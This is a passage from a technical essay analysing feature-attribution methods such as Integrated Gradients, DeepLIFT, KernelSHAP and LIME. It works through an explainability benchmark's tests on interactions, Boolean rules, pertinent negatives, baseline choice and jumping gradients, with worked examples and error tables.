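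Input times gradient does worse. On the last network, it gives age 20 points when the output is 6, because a small change in c near c = 1 has a large effect. No removal order gives age more than 4 points, so the score of 20 is an error rather than a difference in convention. The perturbation-based methods use only c = 0 and c = 1, and they return the same scores for all three models.

Gradient-based methods would have had large errors on another hand-built network for the same rule, which weakens the 0.000 in the benchmark as evidence for them.

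### What training changes

Nobody chooses how a trained network behaves at c = 0.5. In the interaction test, the gradient-based methods' errors rose from zero to between 0.084 and 0.124 on trained networks, while the perturbation-based methods' errors hardly changed. Lee and colleagues expect larger errors on trained networks in general, because an imperfect network may not match the rule on which the expected scores are based.

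The path through values between the categories probably explains the gradient-based methods' errors better than the networks' own mistakes do. Only the gradient-based methods depend on that path, whereas mistakes by the networks should have made the perturbation-based methods less accurate too. The trained networks had also learned the rule well: their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.032, about 2% of the output's variance with the default settings. A network that raised the weight gradually, as the product does, would give Integrated Gradients an expected error of 0.083, close to the measured error of 0.084.

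The cancellation test fits the same explanation. In both tests, the error of Integrated Gradients on the trained network was close to that of Shapley value sampling. Training may have moved the Integrated Gradients scores towards the Shapley values, which would reduce their error in the cancellation test and increase it in the interaction test.

However, the averages can match even when the scores differ, and the pattern isn't general. In Dejl and colleagues' trained networks with two pairs, Integrated Gradients still had about twice the error of Shapley value sampling.

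### Exclusive or

An input can also reverse the sign of another input's weight. The standard example is exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For exclusive or, switching a on raises the output by 1 when b = 0 and lowers it by 1 when b = 1. This function is the negation of Dejl and colleagues' network that outputs 1 if its inputs are equal, and it causes the same difficulty. At (1, 1), both Shapley values are 0, and Integrated Gradients also returns 0 for both inputs on the network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

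A method would also give these scores to two inputs that a model ignores. The model uses both inputs here, so a user who deleted them because of their scores would break it.

Integrated Gradients doesn't return zeros on every network for exclusive or. The following one treats its inputs differently but has the right output for all four combinations:

$$y = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

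At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients assigns −½ to a and ½ to b. The signs depend on how the formula is written, because swapping a and b in it would swap the scores without changing any of the four outputs.

The interaction test contains exclusive or as a special case. According to the documentation, the category in its models may add its own term to the output as well as select the weight of x. If x has a weight of 1 when c = 0 and −1 when c = 1, and c adds 1, the result is exclusive or for x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, removing x first gives expected scores of −1 for x and 1 for c. If the other input were called the category, the signs would be reversed. The Shapley calculation gives both inputs a score of 0, which would have a mean squared error of 1 either way.

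### Scores for pairs and groups

All of these disputes are about how to divide an effect that two inputs have together. One way out is to stop dividing it and give the interaction its own score. The book chapter *Feature Interaction* describes an interaction as the change in the prediction that remains after accounting for the individual effects. For two features with a zero baseline, this means

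$$f(a,b) - f(0,0) = \underbrace{f(a,0) - f(0,0)}_{\text{a alone}} + \underbrace{f(0,b) - f(0,0)}_{\text{b alone}} + \Delta$$

where Δ is the size of the interaction, the same quantity by which the two removal orders differ. The old client's 6 points split into 2 for salary alone, 0 for age alone and 4 for the combination. For exclusive or at (1, 1), the three parts are 1, 1 and −2. They show what the two zeros hide, and they do not depend on a removal order or on values between the categories.

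Several methods extend this idea to models with more features. For two features, the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index returns these three parts. With more features, it averages the pair term over sets of other features already present. The older Shapley Interaction Index also gives the pair a score of Δ, but its scores for single features are the ordinary Shapley values. For the old client, these are 4 and 2, and adding the pair's 4 gives a total of 10 for an output of 6. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives, which don't help with ReLU networks because they are zero wherever they exist.

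Pair scores add a lot of numbers. Ten features have 45 pairs, and a thousand features have 499,500.

Interaction scores can also be hard to interpret. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue that the strength of an interaction is not the same as its contribution to the output. In their example, the Shapley Taylor index gives a positive score to the words "bad" and "awful" in a text, although both words make the text more negative. Suppose that each word alone lowers the output by 3 and both together lower it by 4. The second word then lowers the output by 1 instead of 3, so Δ = −4 + 3 + 3 = 2. This score correctly measures the interaction, but a reader who takes it as a contribution would think that the two words made the text more positive.

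Tsang and colleagues' own method, ArchAttribute, scores the group as a whole. It gives the features in a group I their actual values, leaves all others at the baseline, and records the change:

$$\phi(I) = f(x_I, x'_{\text{others}}) - f(x')$$

For "bad" and "awful", this gives −4. For the old client's salary and age, it gives 6.

The method satisfies a condition that Tsang and colleagues call Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions that each use a separate group of features, each group's score should equal the value of its function. In y = x₁x₂ + x₃, for example, the group of x₁ and x₂ should get x₁x₂, and x₃ should get its own value. Tsang and colleagues report that six other methods for scoring interactions or groups fail this condition. The Shapley Taylor index fails it for the old client because it gives the pair 4 and leaves the other 2 points with salary alone. Integrated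 Gradients satisfies it if one adds the scores within each group.

Adding up the scores would also make the interaction test fairer. Its ten inputs form separate pairs, so each pair's scores should add up to its contribution to the output, which is 6 for the old client. Both removal orders give this total, as do the Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients gives it on all three models above. Input times gradient instead gives 10 on the product and 26 on the network with biases. A test of pair totals would therefore allow any convention about removal order and still detect wrong totals like these, which no convention can justify.

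Testing only the pair's total would not work for cancellation, because the total is 0 when c cancels x, and a method that returned zeros for everything would pass. An auditor also cannot tell from the total whether age mattered. Both purposes require the separate parts, which are 2, 0 and 4 for the old client and w₁x, 0 and −w₁x for a cancelled pair.

In a hand-built network, the designer knows which features belong together. In other models, a program has to find the groups first. Tsang and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to show that an interaction can be present even if the formula contains no product. It is impossible to write this function as the sum of one function of x₁ and one of x₂. Their detector, ArchDetect, compares the outputs at four points, with each feature either at its actual value or at the baseline, and calculates

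$$\omega = \left(\frac{\Delta}{|x_1 - x_1'|\,|x_2 - x_2'|}\right)^2$$

once with all other features at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. The average is the strength of the interaction. For the old client, it is (4/2)² = 4, which equals (w₂ − w₁)² and does not depend on the salary.

The detector finds interactions for one input and one baseline, not for the whole function. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 1, while the two features alone give 2 and 0, so Δ = −1. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the corresponding outputs are 3, 2 and 1, so Δ = 0. In the second case, the unit stays on between the points compared, so a plain sum describes it for this input.

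ArchDetect tests features in pairs, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. Testing every possible group would take far more runs. It then merges interacting pairs that share a feature. If age changes the weight of salary and also the weight of debts, all three become one group. Merging keeps the explanation short, but it fails when one input interacts with all the others. If age changed the weight of every other input in a credit model, the method would return a single group with a single score, equal to the output minus the output at the baseline.

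## Inputs joined by AND and OR

A model can also combine its inputs by a logical rule. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant meets all ten of its conditions, so each condition is necessary for approval. This rule is AND, which outputs 1 if every input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A fire alarm that sounds when any of ten detectors senses smoke follows OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Each detector that senses smoke is sufficient to set off the alarm.

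If all ten inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero, each input gets these scores:

| Definition | AND (loan) | OR (alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (remove one input, keep nine) | 1 | 0 |
| Add one input to the baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ablation gives each of the ten detectors a score of 0, because the other nine keep the alarm on when one is removed. Someone who took these zeros to mean that the detectors were irrelevant could disconnect all ten and disable the alarm. For the loan, ablation gives each condition a score of 1, so the scores add up to 10 even though the output is 1.

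In the Shapley calculation, the first detector to be switched on sets off the alarm, and the last condition to be met triggers approval. Each input is first in a tenth of the orders and last in a tenth, so both rules give each input a score of 0.1. These scores add up correctly, but they are the same whether the inputs are necessary or sufficient. An applicant could learn from the ablation scores, but not from the Shapley scores, that failing a single condition would mean being refused the loan.

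Removing the inputs in a fixed order would give the full point to one input, either the first condition removed (for AND) or the last detector removed (for OR). The ten inputs have identical roles, so nothing justifies favouring one of them.

Lee and colleagues included these rules because predictions often depend on necessary or sufficient conditions. Similarly, the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* contain all 4,096 combinations of 12 Boolean features, for testing explanations of neural networks that solve basic Boolean functions. The Würzburg researchers found that explaining these networks correctly was not trivial for the methods they examined.

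### Saturation

For two inputs that are 0 or 1, OR is the same as min(a + b, 1), which a single ReLU unit can calculate:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

This is the saturating network from the DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues used the one-input version, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), in the Integrated Gradients paper.

At a = b = 1 the sum is 2. The output stops rising when the sum reaches 1, so the gradient is 0 and input times gradient returns 0 for both inputs. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches 1 halfway, so the average slope is ½, as in the version with one input. DeepLIFT's ratio is also ½. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT therefore give each input 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

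This agreement depends on the two inputs being equal. At a = 3 and b = 1, the output is still 1, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT divide it in proportion to the inputs' sizes, giving 0.75 to a and 0.25 to b. The Shapley values remain 0.5 each, since either input alone is enough to produce an output of 1.

The attributions also depend on how the network calculates the function. For inputs of 0 or 1, OR gives the same output as the maximum of the two inputs, which a network can calculate as b + ReLU(a − b). On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b are always equal, so the ReLU's input stays at 0, where its slope is undefined. If the software sets the slope to 0, as is common, Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to a and 1 to b, even though OR treats them alike.

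Unlike OR, AND saturates when both inputs are 0. ReLU(a + b − 1) has a slope of 1 in each input when both are 1, but it is flat for an applicant who fails both conditions. That applicant's output also equals the zero baseline's, so there is no change for a complete method to attribute. Explaining a rejection requires a baseline with a different output.

### The expected scores

The benchmark codes true as +1 and false as −1, for the output as well as the inputs, and uses a different baseline for different inputs. If the output is +1, the baseline b⁻ is the input with everything false. If the output is −1, it is the input with everything true. Lee and colleagues define the expected score as

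$$g_i = \frac{f(b) - f(b^-)}{\sum_j (b_j - b_j^-)/2} \quad \text{if } b_i \ne b_i^-, \qquad g_i = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Suppose four of the ten detectors are active. The numerator is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the denominator is 4, so each active detector gets 0.5 and the others get 0.

These are the Shapley values for that baseline. The six inactive detectors already have their baseline values, so they contribute nothing. Among the other four, whichever is switched on first raises the output by 2, and each of them is first in a quarter of the orders.

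The printed formula gives the right size but the wrong sign whenever the output is −1. For an applicant who fails four of the ten conditions, the baseline is now an applicant who meets all ten, so the numerator is −1 − 1 = −2. The denominator is −4, so the formula gives each failed condition +0.5. The Shapley value is −0.5, because the failures lowered the output from +1 to −1.

The benchmark's software almost certainly does not use the printed sign. AND is true for only one of the 1,024 combinations of ten inputs. If the expected scores had the wrong sign for the other 1,023, a method that returned correct Shapley values would have a mean squared error of about 0.37 on the AND test, but DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had errors of 0.000. A wrong sign would not show up in the OR test, because the output of OR is −1 for only one combination and the effect on the average would round to zero.

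The same errors indicate that the methods received the combination with all conditions met as their baseline. Both methods are complete, so their scores for a rejected applicant can add up to −2 only if the output at the baseline is +1. Of the 1,024 combinations, only the one with all conditions met has that output. This is consistent with the XAI-Units documentation page for *datagenerator.boolean*, which lists a baseline and an expected score for each item in the AND and OR datasets.

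Lee and colleagues describe their formula as counting the features that would have to change for the output to change. This description fits the rejected applicant, who would have to meet all four failed conditions, but not the approved applicant. Failing any one condition would change the approved applicant's output, yet the formula divides the credit among all ten.

### The measured errors

On the hand-built networks, the mean squared errors were:

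| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Input times gradient | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.355 | 0.352 |

A method that returned 0 for every input would have an error of about 0.092. Input times gradient does no better than this on AND, and KernelSHAP's error is almost four times this size on both rules.

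Negating all the inputs and the output turns AND into OR, and OR into AND. Methods that only compare outputs should therefore do equally well on both, and the perturbation-based methods did.

For input times gradient, the difference between 0.094 and 3.287 must come from the networks' wiring. The AND result is what one would expect from a saturated unit. For example, the network

$$y = -1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + \dots + b_{10} - 8)$$

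computes AND, and its slopes are 0 for every rejected applicant. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT would return the expected scores exactly.

The OR result is stranger. According to the XAI-Units documentation page *model.boolean_or*, the OR network has several layers and is equivalent to taking the maximum of its inputs. The slopes of a maximum are never negative and add up to 1. With such slopes, input times gradient could not have an error above 0.1 on this test. But when several detectors are active, they tie for the maximum, and the slope at a tie is not uniquely defined. Software can then return numbers that are not valid slopes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, but a program that sets each ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a slope of 0 instead of 1 at x = 0.

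A slope of 2 for all ten inputs would produce an error of about 3.29, very close to the measured error, but this explanation is only a guess. Integrated Gradients had no error on the same network, so any wrong slopes must be confined to a small part of the path, probably its end.

The zero errors for Integrated Gradients also depend on how the network handles ties. If the network had always assigned the whole change to one of the tied detectors, as b + ReLU(a − b) does, the error for Integrated Gradients would have been about 0.31.

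LIME's errors are easier to explain. With m failed conditions, a variant of the applicant is approved only if it leaves out all m failures, which is rare when m is large. A linear fit that weights all variants equally gives each failure a score of −2/2^(m−1) instead of −2/m. For five failures, this is −0.125 instead of −0.4. Giving distant variants less weight moves the scores towards the ablation scores, which are 0 whenever at least two conditions fail. If LIME used all variants, its error would be between about 0.03 and 0.09, depending on the weights. The measured error of 0.064 is within that range.

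### Why KernelSHAP does so badly

As with cancellation, non-linearity cannot fully explain KernelSHAP's errors, because KernelSHAP would return the exact Shapley values if it used all variants, and those values are the expected scores here. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values and had an error of only 0.010.

The number of variants is a more likely cause. Lee and colleagues do not give a sample count, but the source code of Captum, the library they used, sets a default of 25 model evaluations. The documentation page Captum's *KernelShap* gives 25 in the function's definition and 50 in the explanation below it, but the program uses the value in the definition.

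Ten inputs have 1,024 variants, of which 25 evaluations cover at most 2.4%. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 variants, of which 25 evaluations cover at most 0.0024%. Two of the 25 are always the full input and the baseline. Captum gives each of these a weight of 1,000,000, which in practice fixes the sum of the scores. It draws the other 23 at random and is more likely to draw variants with very few features present or very few missing. It may draw the same variant more than once.

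With ten inputs, 23 random variants must determine nine scores, because the tenth follows from the sum. With twenty inputs, they must determine nineteen.

For a weighted sum, this is enough because all the variants lie exactly on one linear function, so any set of variants that determines the scores gives the right ones. For AND, no linear function fits all the variants, so the scores depend on which variants the program happens to draw. The differences between draws average out only over many variants.

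Treating the non-linear remainder as random noise gives a rough estimate of the resulting error. With d inputs, n variants and σ² for the average squared distance between the outputs and the best linear fit, the standard formula for least squares gives

$$\mathrm{MSE} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d-1}{d}\cdot\frac{2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}\right)}{n - d - 2}$$

For AND with ten inputs, σ² averages about 0.87 over the truth table. The estimated error is 0.34 with 25 variants and 0.12 with 50. The measured errors were 0.355 and 0.352, close to the estimate for the default of 25.

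For cancellation and interaction, exact Shapley values already differ from the expected scores because of the removal order, and sampling adds to this error. Where features interact in pairs, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{KernelSHAP's error} \approx \text{exact Shapley error} \times \frac{n-3}{n-d-2}$$

With 25 variants, sampling multiplies the error by 1.7 for ten inputs and by 7.3 for twenty. The table compares these estimates with the measured errors under the benchmark's default data settings. The last row comes from the XAI-Units *Quickstart* guide, which runs KernelSHAP with Captum's defaults on three pairs of inputs.

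| Test | Inputs | Exact Shapley values | KernelSHAP, estimated for 25 variants | KernelSHAP, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| AND | 10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.355 |
| OR | 10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.352 |
| Interaction | 10 | 0.083 | 0.14 | 0.128 |
| Cancellation | 20 | 0.042 | 0.31 | 0.470 |
| Cancellation (*Quickstart*) | 6 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

The estimate is clearly too low only for cancellation with twenty inputs. There the denominator, n − d − 2, is only 3, so if one of the 23 random variants repeats another, it falls to 2 and the estimate rises to 0.44. The measured error also varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.116.

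KernelSHAP's excess error therefore seems to come almost entirely from using too few samples. The evidence is indirect, since it rests on the default setting and the match with the formula. But a fault in the method itself would have to produce the same errors on five different tests by coincidence.

Dejl and colleagues' experiments on cancellation show a similar pattern. With four inputs, KernelSHAP's squared error was about 1.3 times that of Shapley value sampling, and with ten inputs it was about 1.9 times. The formula gives ratios of 1.2 and 1.7 for 25 variants. In their experiments with 200 or 2,000 inputs, 25 variants would leave most of the scores undetermined.

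### The comparison with Shapley value sampling

Shapley value sampling had a much larger budget. On AND, each random order assigns the whole change of −2 to whichever failed condition enters first. Averaging over m orders gives an expected error of about 0.31/m, so an error of 0.010 corresponds to roughly 30 orders. Each order takes ten model evaluations, one for each input, so the total is about 300, twelve times KernelSHAP's default.

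With 300 evaluations, KernelSHAP would have an estimated error of about 0.015, still slightly worse than Shapley value sampling on this test. Most of the measured gap, 0.355 against 0.010, therefore comes from the difference in budget. With only 25 evaluations, or two and a half orderings of the inputs, the error of Shapley value sampling would rise to about 0.12.

In the *Quickstart* run on cancellation, KernelSHAP used fewer evaluations than Shapley value sampling but took about ten times as long. For KernelSHAP, Captum fits a separate regression for every input it explains, which probably takes longer than running the model when the network is tiny.

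SHAP, another library for computing Shapley values, uses more evaluations by default, with 2,048 plus two for each feature. For ten inputs this is 2,068, about twice the number of variants that exist. Even if SHAP drew the variants at random, KernelSHAP's estimated error on AND would be only 0.002. On cancellation with twenty inputs, its error would fall from 0.470 to about 0.042, slightly below the 0.055 that Lee and colleagues measured for Shapley value sampling.

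*Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a worked example from a third library, Alibi, compares KernelSHAP with Tree SHAP on a classifier trained on the Adult income data. Tree SHAP can calculate Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees, and KernelSHAP's scores approached these values when it had enough model evaluations.

A tester can separate sampling error from other errors by repeating a test with more variants. For ten inputs, running all 1,024 variants takes little compute. KernelSHAP's error would then fall to 0 on AND and OR but stay at about 0.083 on the interaction test, where the remaining error comes from the removal order.

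## Inputs whose zero value carries information

A heart rate of zero means the heart has stopped, so a model that predicts severe heart conditions should react to it strongly. Many attribution methods would still give the heart rate a score of 0 for a patient with this reading.

Lee and colleagues use this example in their test of pertinent negatives, which are inputs whose value of zero matters to the output. The term comes from medicine and criminology. Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*, which explains a classification by both the features that are present and those that are absent. In their medical example, the absence of sputum and chills helps settle a diagnosis. Their method looks for a minimal set of absent features that distinguishes the input from the closest other class.

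*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a set of features whose absence matters to a prediction is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would change the prediction. The result is a set of features to add, without a score for each. It shows that an absence matters by comparing zero with another value the feature could have had, which an attribution method with a zero baseline never does.

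### Two ways to get a score of zero

Let z be 1 if a patient has a heartbeat and 0 if not. Suppose the model's risk score is 1 for a patient with a heartbeat, and that a missing heartbeat multiplies it by m = 3. The simplest formula for this is

$$y = 3 - 2z$$

These are the scores of z for both patients, with each of the two possible baselines:

| Method | No heartbeat (z = 0), baseline 0 | No heartbeat (z = 0), baseline 1 | Heartbeat (z = 1), baseline 0 | Heartbeat (z = 1), baseline 1 |
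|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Feature ablation | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| LIME (no penalty), Shapley values | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Input times gradient multiplies the slope, −2, by the input, 0, so it returns 0 however much a missing heartbeat raises the risk. The method has no baseline setting that could be changed to fix this.

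The other methods return 0 in the first column because the patient is already at the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by a distance of 0, and ablation replaces a 0 with a 0. For LIME and the Shapley calculation, the variant without the feature is identical to the variant with it. With a baseline of 1, all of these methods return 2, the difference between the two patients' risks.

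As with cancellation, completeness gives no warning, because the baseline output already contains all three points of risk.

Integrated Gradients multiplies two factors, so a user can find out why an attribution is zero by looking at each factor separately. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls them the delta (the distance between input and baseline) and the cumulated gradients (the average slope). The patient without a heartbeat has a delta of 0 and an average slope of −2, whereas the average slope would be 0 for an input that the model ignores.

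As with age in the credit model, the scores also depend on which value is coded as 0. If u = 1 stands for a stopped heart, the same model becomes y = 1 + 2u. With a zero baseline, every method, including input times gradient, then gives the patient a score of 2.

Rescaling the inputs has a similar effect. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) describes this for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes scores backwards through a network. If images are normalised to a mean of zero, black background pixels have non-zero values, so the method can give them non-zero scores. If the average heart rate is 75 and the standard deviation is 15, normalising turns a stopped heart's rate of zero into −5, which can then get a high score. An average heart rate becomes 0 and gets a score of 0.

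### What the benchmark expects

Lee and colleagues write that attribution methods should ideally return a non-zero score for a heart rate of zero. Their printed definition of the expected score contradicts this. It is the ablation score with a baseline of zero, so when the heart rate is already zero, ablation changes nothing and the expected score is zero. A method that returned the non-zero score they call for would therefore fail the test.

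The package can avoid this contradiction by using "one" as the baseline instead of the default "zero". Both options are listed in *datagenerator.pertinent_negatives*, XAI-Units' documentation page for the test's data. The paper also uses zero by default, and its definition of this test specifies zero. The published experiment therefore probably used a zero baseline, although neither the paper nor the documentation page states which setting produced the results.

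The choice of baseline determines what the test measures. With a baseline of 1, the test checks whether a method assigns a nonzero attribution to a zero input that affects the output. Input times gradient must then fail on any network, because it assigns zero to every zero input. The other methods would pass on this model if they used the same baseline.

With a baseline of 0, a score of 0 for the stopped heart is correct by definition, so only the patients with a heartbeat can reveal a faulty method. For them, the test checks whether the method's scores reflect that z = 1 removes the extra risk. This is reasonable to test, but it isn't the problem in the heart-rate example.

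The paper and the documentation also describe the multiplier differently. According to the paper, it modifies "the output value" when the feature is 0. XAI-Units' *model.pertinent_negative* page, which covers the hand-built network, describes it as a multiplier for the feature's own weight. If the weight is w and the multiplier is m, a natural reading is that the feature adds w to the output when it is 1 and mw when it is 0.

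Multiplying the whole output would create an interaction like the one between salary and age, so the methods could not all match the same expected scores. If the multiplier changes only the feature's own contribution, the inputs do not interact and the methods agree.

### The measured errors

These are the mean squared errors that Lee and colleagues report, with standard deviations over five trials:

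| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 11.899 ± 4.649 | 0.953 ± 1.419 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.351 ± 0.520 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.345 ± 0.514 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.301 ± 0.490 |
| LIME with ordinary regression | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.247 ± 0.424 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.004 ± 0.000 | 0.230 ± 0.403 |
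| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.218 ± 0.403 |

The paper lists this test among those on which attribution methods did poorly, but on the hand-built networks only input times gradient did. LIME with lasso has an error of 0.004 because of the lasso penalty, as in the weighted-sum test.

The zero errors confirm that the inputs in the hand-built network do not interact. If they did, KernelSHAP's small sample of variants would have produced errors, as it did in the other tests. The zero errors also show that the methods and the expected scores used the same baseline, but not which one, because the methods would match the expected scores with either.

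If the baseline was 0, the formula y = 3 − 2z cannot explain the large error of input times gradient, since the method returns the expected scores for both patients. The hand-built network must have a bend between 0 and 1, as this one does:

$$y = z + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2z)$$

The outputs are still 3 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1, but the ReLU unit is off at z = 1, so the slope there is 1. Input times gradient therefore gives the patient with a heartbeat a score of 1, as if the heartbeat had raised the risk, while the expected score is −2. The squared error is 9, worse than the 4 that a score of 0 would give. Integrated Gradients averages a slope of −5 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, which gives the expected −2. This fits Lee and colleagues' explanation that input times gradient does poorly because gradients describe only the model's local behaviour.

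The size of the errors is also more consistent with a baseline of 0. By default, the multiplier is 10, the weights lie between −1 and 1, and a pertinent negative is 0 half of the time. With a baseline of 1, a zero-valued input would have an expected score of 9w, but input times gradient would return 0 for it on any network. If the weights are spread evenly, each pertinent negative among the ten inputs would add about 1.35 to the method's error, even on trained networks. The measured error of 0.953 on the trained networks is small enough to allow only about one pertinent negative, which could hardly produce the error of 11.899 on the hand-built networks unless their slopes were extremely steep.

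With a baseline of 0, both errors are easier to explain. On a network with a bend like the one above, each pertinent negative would add about 1.67, so seven would give an error of 11.7. Trained networks receive only zeros and ones for these inputs and may connect the two outputs by a nearly straight line, on which input times gradient is correct. The package's default is a single pertinent negative, so this explanation holds only if the experiment used a different setting. If it is right, the whole error on the hand-built networks comes from inputs with the value 1, the equivalent of patients with a heartbeat.

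The errors of the other methods on trained networks are hard to interpret. The networks' predictions had a mean squared error of 1.100 with a standard deviation of 2.022. Because squared errors cannot be negative, a standard deviation this large across five networks means that one error was much bigger than the others. If the other four were equal, they would be about 0.2 and the fifth about 4.7. The attribution errors vary in a similar way, so a single badly fitted network probably accounts for most of each average. Shapley value sampling had the lowest average error, but the difference between it and Integrated Gradients (0.218 against 0.345) is small compared with their standard deviations (0.403 and 0.514).

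### Choosing another baseline

Zero is the default baseline in many programs, but Sarpong and Commey call it "often pathological" because using it conflates a feature's importance with its difference from zero. They add that a straight path from zero can start far from any realistic input, where training has not determined the network's slopes.

Where people know what a normal input looks like, they can use it as the baseline, such as a resting heart rate of 70 for the heart-rate model. Similarly, to explain why a model classified an image of a tissue slide as containing a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from slides without tumours as the baseline. The paper reports clearer maps than with the usual baselines: a zero vector, which may have an unintended meaning to the model; the average of the dataset, which tends to favour the more common class; and a random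 patch, which may come from the same class as the slide.

Using a baseline from the opposite class requires labelled examples and a choice of which class to compare with. An input that equals its baseline value still scores 0, so this baseline only changes which input values the method misses.

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, usually drawn from the data, instead of relying on a single one. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this makes the scores more stable in practice. The same paper mentions work in particle physics that combines this approach with knowledge of the field by averaging over background events.

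For the patient without a heartbeat, Expected Gradients returns 2 × p, where p is the share of baseline patients who have one. The score is 1.98 if 99% do and 1 if half do, as in the benchmark's default data. The same patient would therefore get different scores in two hospitals that use the same model but whose baseline patients have different values of p.

Using the average patient as a single baseline takes less computation but can mislead. If half of the patients have a heartbeat, the average is z = 0.5, a value no real patient can have. The network with the bend outputs 0.5 for this average patient, so Integrated Gradients gives the stopped heart a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, although no comparison with a real patient gives more than 2. Expected Gradients still returns 1 because it compares only with real patients.

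Using many baselines takes more computing time. With 100 baselines and 50 points on each path, one explanation requires 5,000 gradients. Picking random points on random paths reduces that number but makes the scores noisier. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses six baselines by default and gives more weight to those with a better fitness score. This could reduce the influence of unsuitable baselines, but the user has to trust the fitness score.

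*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the baseline matters on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It used DiffID to compare Integrated Gradients with two methods that follow other paths from the baseline to the image. DiffID is high if adding the highest-scoring pixels quickly restores the network's prediction and removing them quickly destroys it.

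| Method | Black image (zero) | Average colour | Blurred copy of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy nearly doubled the result for Integrated Gradients. The paper's own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, beats ordinary Integrated Gradients by 0.189 with the zero baseline but by only 0.010 with the blurred one, so most of its advantage comes from being less sensitive to a poor baseline. DiffID also has to fill in missing pixels, which may favour baselines that resemble the fill.

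The ranking of baselines differs for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared a zero baseline with a mask token, a padding token and an average. It found that zero was the most reliable overall, although the mask token did slightly better in one comparison, and that the padding token and average were the worst. Lee and colleagues used an empty string or a white-space token in their text experiment because they considered it more natural than a zero vector.

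## Outputs and gradients that jump

Two almost identical inputs can get very different attribution scores. The difference is suspicious if the model's output is also almost identical for both, but if the output jumps between them, the scores should jump too.

A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient jumps wherever a unit turns on or off. The output itself can jump in decision trees and other models with hard cut-offs, such as a lender's rule that adds a point to the credit score once a salary reaches a certain level.

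### A gradient that jumps

Lee and colleagues illustrate the first kind with ReLU(x − 100), which resembles Shrikumar and colleagues' ReLU with a bias of −10. These are the results just below and just above 100, with a zero baseline:

| | x = 99.99 | x = 100.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.01 |
| Slope | 0 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 100.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 0.01 |
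| Feature ablation, Shapley value | 0 | 0.01 |

Input times gradient multiplies the new slope by the whole distance from zero, although the unit is on for only the last 0.01 of that distance. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the path, which gives about 0.0001, and multiplies it by the distance of 100.01 to get 0.01. DeepLIFT divides the 0.01 rise in the unit's output by the 100.01 rise in its summed input, which also gives about 0.0001.

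In practice, a program estimates the average slope from a limited number of points, so the score can jump again. Suppose it divides the path into 50 equal parts and takes the slope in the middle of each. At x = 101.01, all 50 points lie below 100, so the score is 0. At x = 101.02, the last point lies just above 100, and the score is 101.02/50 = 2.02. The correct scores are 1.01 and 1.02.

### Shattered gradients

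A deep network has many units that can turn on or off, so its slope can change many times over a short distance. Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) called this shattered gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They studied randomly initialised networks to find out why very deep networks are hard to train.

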